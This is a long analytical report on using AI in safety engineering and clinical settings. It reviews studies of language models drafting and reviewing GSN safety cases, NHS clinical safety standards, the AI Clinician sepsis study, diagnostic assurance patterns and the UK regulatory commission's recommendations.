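The closest experiment he cites is Dell'Acqua and colleagues' (2023) field study of 758 business consultants. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who didn't. This supports the idea that AI can make skilled people worse at their own jobs, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for safety engineers, who have more training in looking for problems.

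The formula assumes, in the AI's favour, that the engineer keeps every real hazard on the AI's list and loses no time to the false ones. If half of the entries need correction, as they did with ChatGPT-4, correcting them takes time the engineer could have spent searching for hazards.

### Who should go first?

Siddique compares four ways to divide the work:

- **AI first:** The AI makes a list and the engineer reviews it. He considers this the usual arrangement today, and it exposes the engineer to all four mechanisms.
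- **Separate work:** Engineers and the AI make their own lists without seeing each other's, and a lead engineer merges them.
- **Paperwork only:** Engineers do the whole analysis, and the AI formats it, fills in templates and cross-references the standards.
- **Human first:** The engineer makes a list, and the AI then looks for gaps in it.

In the human-first arrangement, the engineer finds 85 of 100 hazards. The AI could find 65% of the other 15, but seeing the engineer's list makes it 30% less likely to do so, and the engineer accepts only 70% of its suggestions. That adds about 5 hazards, for a total of 90. In the paperwork arrangement, the total is just under the engineer's own 85, because the AI does a little of the real analysis along with the paperwork. For instance, it might choose a severity rating while filling in a template.

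Siddique reports a lower result for the AI-first arrangement (68%) than for separate work (88%) or human first (90%), but the figures rest on different assumptions. The 88% is for three engineers, while the 68% is for one. The 68% also includes the 40% cut in time, which the formulas for the other arrangements leave out, although Siddique writes that some time pressure would affect them too. The next table applies his formulas to one engineer throughout, with and without the cut.

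| Arrangement | As printed | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer without AI | 85% | 85% | 51% |
| AI first | 68% | 70% | 68% |
| Separate work | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Paperwork only | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| Human first | 90% | 90% | 67% |

With full time, the order hardly changes, and AI first is still far behind. With less time, the picture is different. AI first now does slightly better than human first, and much better than a hurried engineer with no AI. The printed loss of 17 points compares a hurried engineer who has AI with an unhurried one who does not. Much therefore depends on whether managers respond to the AI by cutting the schedule. Siddique expects them to do so repeatedly, because a missing hazard leaves no trace in the finished document and the shorter schedule appears to have cost nothing. (His formulas are harsh on this point. They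 assume that 40% less time means 40% fewer hazards, whereas an engineer probably finds the obvious ones in the first few hours.)

The 84% for separate work cannot be quite right either, because the merged list includes everything the engineer found, which is already 85%. The formula treats 12% of hazards as missed by both people and AI, but does not apply this to the engineer working alone. The true figure would be between 85%, if the AI found nothing new, and 95%, if the two missed hazards independently.

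Siddique also calculates how good the AI has to be before the AI-first arrangement matches an engineer without AI. He prints a figure of 0.74, but his formula gives

0.85 × (1 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10 × 0.85) ≈ 0.84.

With an AI at 0.74, the final list would reach only 76%. This corrected figure makes more sense, because an engineer who adds so little cannot make up for an AI that is much worse than a person. It also strengthens Siddique's published warning.

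An AI above that level would reverse the result. If it found 90% of hazards, going AI first would find 91% and human first 92%, so the order would barely matter. Today's models may be closer to 90% than to 65% on some systems. No team can find out, because measuring the percentage requires a complete list of hazards, which nobody has. This uncertainty is the best argument for letting the engineer go first, because that order cannot do worse than the engineer alone, however weak the AI is, as long as the engineer keeps the full time.

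Independent reviewers have a related problem when they assess a *failure mode and effects analysis*, a table of the ways each part of a system can fail and what happens next. A table that experienced engineers thought through can look identical to an AI draft that somebody skimmed. Siddique therefore wants assessors to ask whether the engineers or the AI went first, what evidence there is of the AI's ability on comparable work, and who originally proposed each entry. Existing standards for software tools require checking only whether a tool's output is correct, so a plausible list that leaves out a failure would pass.

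At Mill Lane, the answers would support the assumption that the hazard log is complete. An answer such as "Two engineers worked for a week without seeing the AI's list, and the AI then added three entries" is a better reason to believe that assumption than the length of the log.

### Drafting the safety case

Engineers often start a safety case from an *argument pattern*, a template taken from earlier successful cases, with gaps for the new system's details. A typical line is "{System} architecture is protected against identified security threats", and the template may include a note to repeat a branch of the argument for each threat.

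Odu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could fill in such patterns. They rewrote each pattern as a list of short formal statements, one for every box and arrow, and asked the models for a complete case. In some runs they added an explanation of GSN, a worked example or facts about the system. They compared 320 generated cases with cases experts had written for the same four systems.

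The models did very badly without a pattern or any other help. In a separate set of runs, their safety cases never scored above 0.23 for similarity in meaning to the experts' cases, where 1 means identical text. The models used the same letter for different kinds of box, left out labels and added a box called "Inference", which does not exist in GSN.

With a pattern, the results depended heavily on whether the models also received facts about the system. These are the scores for GPT-4o:

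| System | Pattern and facts | Pattern without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.90–0.92 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Underwater robot | 0.83–0.92 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Pump for pain relief | 0.73–0.81 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Instant messaging software | 0.70–0.71 | 0.54–0.59 |

The model had learned what a safety case looks like, but it had no information about how the pump worked or what tests the engineers had run. The collision avoidance system seems to be an exception, probably because its pattern contains many complete sentences that need no added details, so a model can score well by copying them.

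The scores should be read with some care. Odu and colleagues took the facts from publications that describe the systems. For the pump and the messaging software, those publications also contain the experts' safety cases, which probably made the task easier than it would be in a new project. Similarity is also a poor measure of safety, because "The risk of overinfusion is controlled" and "The risk of overinfusion is not controlled" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

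Both models had trouble with instructions such as "one or more". A pattern may require a branch for each hazard without giving the number of hazards, and the models produced too many branches, too few, or the same branch twice. The correct number of branches depends on the system, and only a hazard analysis can determine it.

The pattern for the collision avoidance system also includes the assumption that "All relevant threats have been identified". A model that fills in the pattern correctly will copy that sentence into the finished case whether or not anyone has looked for threats. An engineer writing the sentence by hand might question whether it was true.

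An earlier thesis by Sivakumar (2024), *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared GPT-4's drafts with three published safety cases and similarly found that the drafts were very close in meaning and moderately accurate. Odu and colleagues recommended that people and AI share the work. Newer models would surely make fewer formatting mistakes, but somebody would still need to supply the test results, and the draft would be only as complete as the hazard list it was based on.

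Engineers come to understand a safety argument's assumptions and limits partly by writing it. Those who only edit an AI's draft, even a good one, may therefore know the argument less well when something goes wrong.

### Reviewing the safety case

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) used AI as the reviewer. They converted four published GSN cases into structured text. The cases covered a lane-keeping system, a self-driving car's prediction software, a pain-relief pump and a messaging server. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then reviewed each case under the four steps in the GSN standard, from understanding the argument to trying to defeat it. With three styles of instruction and five repeats, this produced 960 reviews.

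The models also rated each case from 1 (no change needed) to 5 (totally flawed). They hardly agreed on individual cases, although their average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the four models scored between −0.16 and 0.15. This statistic tends to be low when most ratings are bunched in the middle, so the models may have disagreed less than it suggests. Still, a developer who disliked one model's rating could easily have found another model that gave a more favorable one.

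One member of the team then rated the reviews, again with 1 as the best score. The models did much better with step-by-step instructions than with a simple request. They were most useful on problems of form, such as missing support or two boxes with the same label. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four, averaged 1.9 for usefulness on form when it also had a worked example, and between 2.8 and 3.0 on the other three steps, which require knowledge of the system.

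One goal in the pump's safety case is that overinfusion, a dangerous overdose of painkiller, "is mitigated", but the case gives no support for it. DeepSeek-R1 found the gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash found it too, but wrongly reported that a goal about underinfusion also lacked support, when it had plenty. The safety case used the label G3 for both goals.

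False alarms like this take a reviewer a few minutes to check. Omissions are more serious, and every model sometimes overlooked goals that had no support, even where the diagram marked them as unfinished. The models also flagged documents that the cases cited but nobody had given them, whereas a human reviewer would have asked for the documents.

Yu and colleagues conclude that AI can help human reviewers but not replace them. Their evidence fits this conclusion but is limited. A single assessor rated all 960 reviews. The study also had no list of known flaws, so it could not measure what share of serious problems the models found. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. A more informative test would plant errors in good safety cases, some in the form and some in the reasoning, and count how many of them current models and human experts each find.

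### Can newer models judge a plan?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested much stronger models in a related field, on whether they can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Like a safety case, a proposal contains an argument that a reviewer has to assess without knowing the outcome.

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident and the two proposals were at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

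Both steps helped the researchers agree. Agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% among confident judgements after it, and to an estimated 77% on the final pairs. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Safety case reviewers could do the same with little effort by reading the case alone, discussing it, and then revising their judgements.

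Baig and colleagues report that leading models agreed with the researchers' choice on about 41% to 60% of pairs, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Tossing a coin for each of 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so the test provides little evidence that any of the models could do the task and cannot show which was best.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, one model's low score may be bad luck, but one would expect at least some of that general ability to show up here.

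This result has several limitations. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal matched the question's wording. A commenter under *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used little reasoning and no web search. The "right" answers are also only the researchers' preferences, since nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better.

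AI already does very well where results come back quickly. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. A separate program wrote the code, so that the test measured how well the models chose experiments. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

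Safety engineering includes tasks with quick feedback and tasks without it. An AI searching for combinations of fog, glare and damage that make a stop-sign detector fail can test each one and learn from the result within minutes, much as in Sherburn's experiment. An AI gets no such feedback when it decides whether a hazard list is complete, or whether a trial with nurses provides enough evidence about patients. The results so far favour giving AI the first kind of task and using it only as an extra critic for the second.

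The critic should preferably not be the model that wrote the draft. In Hong's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A team that lets one model list the hazards, write the argument and approve it could end up with three consistent documents that all omit the same hazard.

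## How is the safety of clinical AI advice argued?

An AI tool that gives advice about NHS patients in England needs two safety cases, one from its maker and one from the organisation that uses it. Two NHS standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 require this. DCB0129 applies to makers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, GP practices and others that deploy it. Both cover health software in general, whether or not it counts as a medical device.

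### One tool, two safety cases

The two standards require much the same work. Each organisation appoints a *clinical safety officer*, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who oversees the work and approves the documents. It keeps a hazard log, which records how each hazard could arise, how it could harm a patient, which safeguards apply and how much risk remains. It also writes a *clinical safety case report*, which presents the argument and evidence at one point in the product's life, such as its launch or a major update. Senior managers then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

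The maker gives its report to the hospital, which has to add what the maker could not know. For example, the maker's log for the program that suggests insulin doses might include the hazard that the program calculates a dose from an old glucose reading. As a safeguard, the program rejects any reading more than an hour old, and the maker can test that it does. But on one ward with poor wireless coverage, the meters upload late and the program treats the upload time as the time of the reading, so an old reading can pass the check. Only the hospital can discover this. Its safety officer adds the hazard to the hospital's own log, the nurses start confirming the time of each reading, and the managers decide whether that is enough.

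Both standards predate today's AI tools. Under their guidance, the safety officer rates each hazard for severity and likelihood. Likelihood is hard to rate for software that learned its behaviour from data. For example, someone has to decide what a dangerous dose is and count how often the model recommends one.

### The AI Clinician

A team at Imperial College London and the University of York made a safety argument for a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a reaction to infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors raise patients' blood pressure with fluids from a drip and with *vasopressors*, drugs that tighten blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

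According to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020), the program, called the AI Clinician, reads 48 items from the patient's record and recommends a dose range for both treatments every four hours. It learned by *reinforcement learning*, a method in which software works out which actions lead to the highest reward. The reward was positive if a past patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and negative if the patient had died.

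In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS, the York method for machine learning, to this program. They could not check its doses against correct ones, because experts disagree on what is correct. Experts do agree that some doses are obviously dangerous, so the team used clinical opinion and published research to define four of these, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They then counted how often clinicians had made these choices across 984,269 dosing decisions in MIMIC-III, a database of past intensive care patients.

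| Hazard | The patient's condition | The hazardous decision | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and almost no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
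| D | Blood pressure of 75 or more, high pressure in the central veins, and over 10 litres of fluid already retained | The maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Blood pressure here means the average pressure in the arteries, in millimetres of mercury. Pressure in the central veins is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

The team ran the AI Clinician on the same records. It recommended hazardous doses less often than clinicians had given them for A, B and D. For C the difference was not statistically significant. (Each patient contributes many decisions, and the test treats them all as independent, so it probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.)

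Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a decision in the records matched one of the four hazards, and retrained the model. They found the 30-point figure by trial and error.

| Who decides | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions | Reduction, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 6% |
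| Modified AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 12% |

(One decision can fit two hazards, so the clinicians' figures in the first table add up to more than 21,489.)

In a safety case, this is evidence that the modified model recommends these four hazardous actions a little less often than clinicians chose them. A reviewer would probably be more interested in the 18,929 hazardous recommendations that remain. A penalty makes the model less likely to recommend a hazardous action but does not rule it out. All four hazards have exact thresholds, so a simple software check could catch every one of these recommendations and ask the doctor to reconsider. Festor and colleagues mention safeguards that block unsafe actions, but they tested only the change in reward.

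They also estimated how much the change reduced performance. On the model's own scoring scale, the original scored 99.5, the modified version 90 and the clinicians about 0. Part of the drop from 99.5 to 90 is automatic, because only the modified version loses points for hazardous decisions. These scores are not survival rates and are less reliable than the hazard counts.

### What past patients cannot show

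The records only show what happened to patients under the doses that doctors chose, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened under the AI's doses. To do this, they look for past patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI recommends. Suppose the AI recommends a high dose of vasopressor for a certain kind of patient, and doctors gave this dose to 4 out of 1,000 such patients. The estimate then depends on four people. Their doctors may also have had an unrecorded reason for the unusual dose, so the four may not resemble the other 996.

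For this reason, Festor and colleagues did not try to measure whether patients did worse after decisions the study counted as unsafe. The claim that these decisions are dangerous therefore depends on expert judgement and earlier research.

Some of these decisions were probably good. In hazard A, clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have chosen to tolerate it. The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, but expects some dying patients remained in the data. In hazard B, a doctor may deliberately raise blood pressure after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain.

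This matters for the comparison because hazard A accounts for most of the clinicians' hazardous decisions. The clinicians made 2,560 more hazardous decisions than the modified model, so if one in six of their 15,630 decisions under hazard A was reasonable, their total would fall below the model's. But the model's total would also fall wherever it had made the same choice for the same patient, so it is unclear from these figures which total would be lower.

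Festor and colleagues name hazards beyond these four that a finished product would have to deal with, such as giving a large amount of fluid quickly to someone with heart failure. Habli and colleagues describe a different kind of hazard. The AI Clinician does not use the patient's earlier states when it recommends a dose, so it could suggest a sudden jump in vasopressor that no doctor would make. Checks for the four hazards would not detect this jump, because each hazard concerns the dose at one moment.

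The AI Clinician was a proof of concept, and the study was not meant to show that it was ready for patients. The team deferred testing it on a ward with doctors who could accept or reject its advice.

### A pattern for diagnosis

Diagnostic tools are easier to test in one respect, because specialists can often establish afterwards what disease the patient had. Many published studies report that an AI matches specialists on a set of scans. Few of them argue that the AI would do as well in a clinic, though readers may conclude that it would.

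Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning in Medical Diagnosis Systems*, set out this unstated argument, using the diagnosis of retinal disease as an example. They identified what a convincing case would need to add, and turned the result into a GSN pattern that other teams can fill in. For an invented tool that reads eye scans and advises on how urgently a patient should see a specialist, an argument of this kind might run:

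- Goal: The tool's advice is good enough to use for adults at this eye clinic.
  - Context: The clinic's scanner, its patients, and what staff do with the advice.
  - Goal: The standard for "good enough" is the right one.
  - Goal: The tool meets that standard on scans it has never seen.
  - Goal: The test scans resemble the clinic's own.
  - Goal: The training data and their labels were suitable.
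  - Goal: Staff can tell when to doubt the advice.

The published study typically supports only the goal about scans the tool has never seen. The other goals need separate evidence, and the goal about the standard is easy to overlook. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans show urgent disease. One tool misses 10 of the 50 and raises 40 false alarms. A second tool misses 40 and raises 10 false alarms. Both are right on 950 scans, or 95%, but the second would leave four times as many people at risk of losing their sight. Anyone claiming that the AI "matches specialists" should therefore specify which errors the researchers compared.

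### The clinician and the tool together

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, object that arguments like Picardi's concentrate on whether the AI itself is safe and do not fully cover how clinicians use it. An invented example shows how much this can matter, even when the tool's accuracy stays the same. A tool misses 50 of 1,000 melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. The dermatologist who checks its results would miss one melanoma in ten when working alone. If she checks the tool's results just as carefully, she overlooks 5 of the 50. If she has come to trust the tool and accepts 80% of its harmless results without checking them, she misses 40 of the 50 that way and 1 of the 10 she does check, for a total of 41.

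Hagiwara and colleagues looked for such problems with STPA, the method that asks when each command or action in a system would be dangerous. They treated the dermatologist as part of the system, and listed five hazards:

- The clinician relies too heavily on the tool.
- The clinician distrusts the tool and ignores good advice.
- The tool's explanations are unclear or inconsistent.
- Communication between clinician and tool breaks down.
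- The clinician misunderstands what the output means.

From these, they derived 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, the tool gives an explanation that is technically correct but does not fit how the clinician thinks about the problem, so the clinician draws the wrong conclusion, an error that no test of the model's accuracy would reveal.

The team also built a prototype screen with a warning. Methods for showing which parts of an image influenced an AI's diagnosis do not always agree, and the warning is meant to prompt the clinician to look again when they disagree strongly. The team tried this on 40 images of moles and melanomas. For each image, two methods highlighted the areas that mattered most, and the team divided the area both had highlighted by the total area either had highlighted. The average was 0.13, which means that less than a quarter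 of each highlighted area overlaps with the other if the two are the same size.

The agreement score would not work well as a warning. The team treats a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement, but scores averaged 0.13 and varied little, so nearly every image would trigger the warning and clinicians would soon stop reading it. In the team's worked example, the tool classifies an unusual mole as a melanoma with high confidence, and an agreement score of 0.363 prompts the clinician to review the case further. But that score is almost three times the average, so by this measure the explanations for that mole agreed unusually well. A second pair of methods, which compare concepts instead of areas of the image, agreed much more often, with an average of 0.70 on a different scale.

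The study involved no clinicians and did not test whether disagreement between the methods predicts a wrong diagnosis. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods could agree and reflect the same mistake. Their list of hazards is more useful than their warning to someone writing a safety case, because each hazard can go into the hazard log with its own safeguard and test.

### When the work around the tool changes

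Intensive care nurses prepare and adjust many intravenous drugs, and errors are common. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project studied how using highly automated equipment for some of this work would affect safety assurance. It examined what assurance patients, staff and regulators would want, how well existing methods can evaluate such equipment, and whether those methods could meet all three groups' needs.

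Existing methods might struggle with, for example, a pump that adjusts a vasopressor by itself. Today, a nurse who changes the dose can also notice the patient's skin colour, a swollen arm or a loose tube, although none of this is part of the task "adjust the pump". If the pump adjusted itself, she would come less often. When it reached its limit and sounded an alarm, she would have to take over a patient she had not followed for hours.

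A safety case for this pump might assume that a nurse can take control at any time, but the pump itself has made that assumption less reasonable than it was before. *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence in patient care* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) lists handover between AI and clinicians, and clinicians' awareness of the situation, among the problems that designers need to consider from the start. The hospital could test the assumption by simulating the alarm and timing how long nurses take to understand the situation. It could also schedule the bedside checks that no longer happen as a matter of course.

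A program that only gives advice can have the same effect. If a doctor used to work through the whole chart to choose a dose, and now reads it only when the program's suggestion looks odd, the safety case can no longer be based on her noticing everything she used to.

### Who answers for harm?

Habli and colleagues discuss moral responsibility, which they separate from legal liability. Philosophers commonly hold people responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood it well enough. A doctor who follows the AI Clinician controls the final decision, but not how the program reached its recommendation, and usually cannot find out. The developers do not fully meet the two conditions either, because they cannot foresee every patient or explain every output. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved meets them robustly. They want developers and safety engineers to share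 the responsibility, which now tends to fall on the clinician.

In their view, calling the program "advisory" does not solve the problem, because the clinician must still either work out the treatment herself, in which case the program adds little, or accept its advice blindly.

The doctor often has a third option, which is to quickly check something that the program cannot check at all. Some of Habli and colleagues' examples are of this kind. Patients lose fluid in ways that no electronic record captures, so the program may recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly swollen with it. A blood result may be so strange that the sample was probably faulty. Looking for swelling takes much less time than planning the whole treatment, but the doctor can't do it if the hospital gives her only thirty seconds per patient. She also has to know to look for it, and whoever wrote the safety case is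 responsible for telling her.

Under English law, legal claims must be made against people or organisations, because software cannot be a defendant. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of senior lawyers, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A patient suing for negligence must show that someone fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional, and an NHS trust normally pays for its staff's negligence. A patient can also claim against the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness, although lawyers disagree about whether software on its own counts as a product.

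Suppose the doctor follows the advice and gives the swollen patient more fluid, and his lungs fill up. "The computer recommended it" is a poor defence, since she could have seen the swelling. But if the maker knew that the program could not detect swelling and did not tell the hospital, the maker shares the blame. If the maker warned the hospital but the hospital never trained its doctors, more of the blame shifts to the hospital.

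Suppose she overrides the advice. The program recommends a vasopressor, but she believes the blood pressure sensor has slipped, and the patient gets worse. If the sensor looked loose and she replaced it at once, her decision was reasonable despite the bad result. It would be harder to defend if she habitually ignored the program's advice. In either case, much depends on what she could have known at the time and not only on whether she followed the advice, so a short note of her reason helps both the patient's next doctor and any later investigation.

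The two NHS safety cases record who knew about each hazard and who agreed to control it. This record can help to divide responsibility, but it does not determine who pays compensation. Members of the National AI Commission, which advised the British government on regulating AI in healthcare, agreed at their second meeting that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to using AI.

### The Commission's recommendations

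The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) heard from more than 12,000 people before publishing its report on 10 September. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, had set up the independent commission in September 2025. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the main proposals. New AI models would be authorised in stages, which the agency compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as anyone used it. The public would be able to look up safety information about each device, including incidents, and the MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers.

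HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes contracts between makers and healthcare providers that would set out which risk controls each side must supply, partly so that front-line staff do not carry all the responsibility after a tool goes live. Health departments would develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready to use a particular product. The Commission also asks the health department to bring organisations together so that patients have access to redress after substandard care, but this recommendation does not say who should pay.

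The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October and set out initial next steps for each, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme that tests new ways of regulating AI devices. This phase will focus on monitoring devices after they reach the market, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The recommendations are still plans, so makers must follow the existing rules for now.

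The Commission discussed clinical safety standards as one of the health system's current sources of assurance, alongside device regulation. Neither the MHRA's announcement of the report nor HTN's summary uses the term "safety case", but several of the Commission's proposals would fit easily into one. Under staged authorisation, for example, the top claim could start as "acceptably safe in three hospitals where a consultant reviews every recommendation" and widen as evidence came in.

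An explicit argument would also expose a weakness in the evidence from those first hospitals. Consultants who know they are supervising a learner will probably check its work more carefully than they will two years later. The first stage can show how often the model gives dangerous advice, but it tells us much less about how often tired staff will catch that advice once the model is no longer treated as a learner. A regulator who received only the monitoring figures might not notice this. In a safety case, the maker would have to write down the assumption that clinicians keep checking, and someone could then propose a way to measure whether they do.

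The NHS standards also cover software that device regulation does not. According to HTN, the MHRA has confirmed that some programs that only transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review are not medical devices. But such a program can leave an allergy out of a summary, and an NHS hospital that uses one would still need a clinical safety case under DCB0160.

### The United States and the European Union

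The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked makers of infusion pumps for safety cases since 2010, but does not generally require them for AI. In MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, an engineer who had to write one for a pump in 2017 recalls wondering what it could add to the team's existing design documents, risk files and test reports. Those documents contain most of the evidence for a safety case, but without a safety case, a reviewer must work out the argument alone.

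The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a plan for future updates, including how they will test them. Updates that follow the approved plan do not need a new application. This addresses the same problem as the Commission's lifecycle approach. US law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if it lets clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption makes sense only if clinicians have the time and knowledge to do that review.

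In the EU, makers of medical devices must manage risks, evaluate clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale. Many follow ISO 14971, an international standard that requires a file of hazards, safeguards and residual risks, much like the NHS hazard log. Neither EU rules nor the standard requires a safety case. Hagiwara and colleagues add that EU device rules predate the widespread use of AI and give limited guidance on risks that arise between clinician and tool. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap. As passed, it requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias.

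Whether software counts as a product under liability law is still an open question in England, but the EU's new product liability rules explicitly treat it as one. These rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

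## Can AI advice in emergencies and crises be reviewed this way?

Emergency services can review most of an argument before an emergency, but during one they have time to check only a few assumptions. A dispatcher has seconds to work out whether a patient's heart has stopped. A flood manager may have a few hours to decide whether to order an evacuation, and a government in a pandemic may have a few days to decide whether to close schools.

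Time is short, and the evidence is often poor because callers panic, sensors break and early reports contradict each other. Conditions may also be new, and past records are of little help with an unknown virus or a flood higher than any before it. People's values also conflict. For example, closing schools may protect older people but harm children, and testing can't settle whether that is fair.

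### An assurance case for a pandemic policy

In *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models*, Habli, Sujan and colleagues (2020) proposed treating pandemic simulations like flight control software or pacemakers, because a wrong result could harm many people. Their example is Report 9, in which a team at Imperial College London simulated how different public health measures would affect deaths from COVID-19 and demand for healthcare.

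The proposed case has evidence, scientific claims and policy claims, with three arguments to support and connect them. The examples in this table are invented:

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | What the simulation produced | With schools closed, demand peaks at 900 critical care beds |
| Confidence argument | Why anyone should trust that result | Engineers have tested the code, and its settings suit the new virus |
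| Scientific claim | What a measure would do | Closing schools would keep demand below the 1,000 beds available |
| Scientific argument | Why the evidence supports the scientific claim | Demand stays below 1,000 at every plausible infection rate |
| Policy claim | What the government should do | Close schools for eight weeks |
| Policy argument | Why the scientific claim justifies the policy | The government judges that the lives saved outweigh the lost teaching |

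The confidence argument for Report 9 would have been hard to write. The team had adapted a model built for pandemic influenza, so someone had to show that its old settings suited a different virus. Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, told *The Times* that the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". Habli and colleagues consider the lack of documentation defensible given the deadlines, but write that in a safety-critical setting it would significantly undermine confidence in the results.

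Report 9 also assumed that 30% of hospitalised COVID-19 patients would need critical care, meaning invasive mechanical ventilation. This figure, which came from early cases in the UK, China and Italy, was much too high. In many other countries, "critical care" includes gentler help with breathing, such as air delivered under pressure through a mask. Early official advice in the UK to put patients on ventilators promptly also raised the figure.

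Such an assumption can change the conclusion about whether hospitals can cope, even when the forecast of infections stays the same. As an invented example, suppose a region expects 2,000 COVID-19 patients in hospital at the peak and has 400 critical care beds. The region is 200 beds short if 30% of the patients need critical care, but has 100 to spare if 15% do.

The Imperial team had stated the 30% assumption openly, but somebody also had to ask what could make it wrong. A doctor who knew Italian hospitals might have quickly spotted the difference in definitions. The effect of the ventilation advice was harder to foresee, because the percentage depended on how doctors treated patients and could change whenever the advice did. The percentage therefore needed to be checked again as hospital data came in.

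According to Habli and colleagues, Report 9 made some policy claims but gave no policy argument. When they redrew part of its scientific argument in GSN, they recorded that it left out economic effects and harm to people with other illnesses. A policy argument would have to weigh both, including the harm from delayed cancer diagnoses, and consider what rival models predicted. Scientists would be responsible for whether their results could be trusted, and ministers for how they weighed those results against other considerations, so ministers could not fully defend a policy by saying "We followed the science."

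Habli and colleagues reconstructed part of one argument after Report 9 appeared. They did not test whether officials could write and review a complete case in the few days available.

### What carries over to AI

The Imperial model was a simulation with rules and settings that people had chosen. A critic with access to the program could change the share of patients expected to need critical care from 30% to 15% and run it again. A machine learning forecast usually has no such setting, so reviewers have to vary its inputs and test its outputs, as they would for a stop-sign detector. A language model may give "30% will need critical care" as a reason for its advice, but this does not prove that the advice depended on that figure.

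The separation of science from policy carries over to emergencies. If an AI simply recommends closing schools during an outbreak, it combines the evidence with a policy judgement, and a reader cannot tell how it weighed lives against lost teaching. Officials could instead ask it what effects closing schools would have, and make the policy argument themselves. They would still need a confidence argument, particularly if the developer had trained the model before the virus existed.

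### Recognising a cardiac arrest by telephone

When someone's heart stops, each minute without defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by about 10%. Call handlers fail to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022). The Danish company Corti makes software that monitors emergency calls and alerts the handler to a possible cardiac arrest, but the handler makes the final decision.

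Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the software on live calls in Copenhagen. Whenever it detected a possible arrest, a computer chose at random whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed arrests (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

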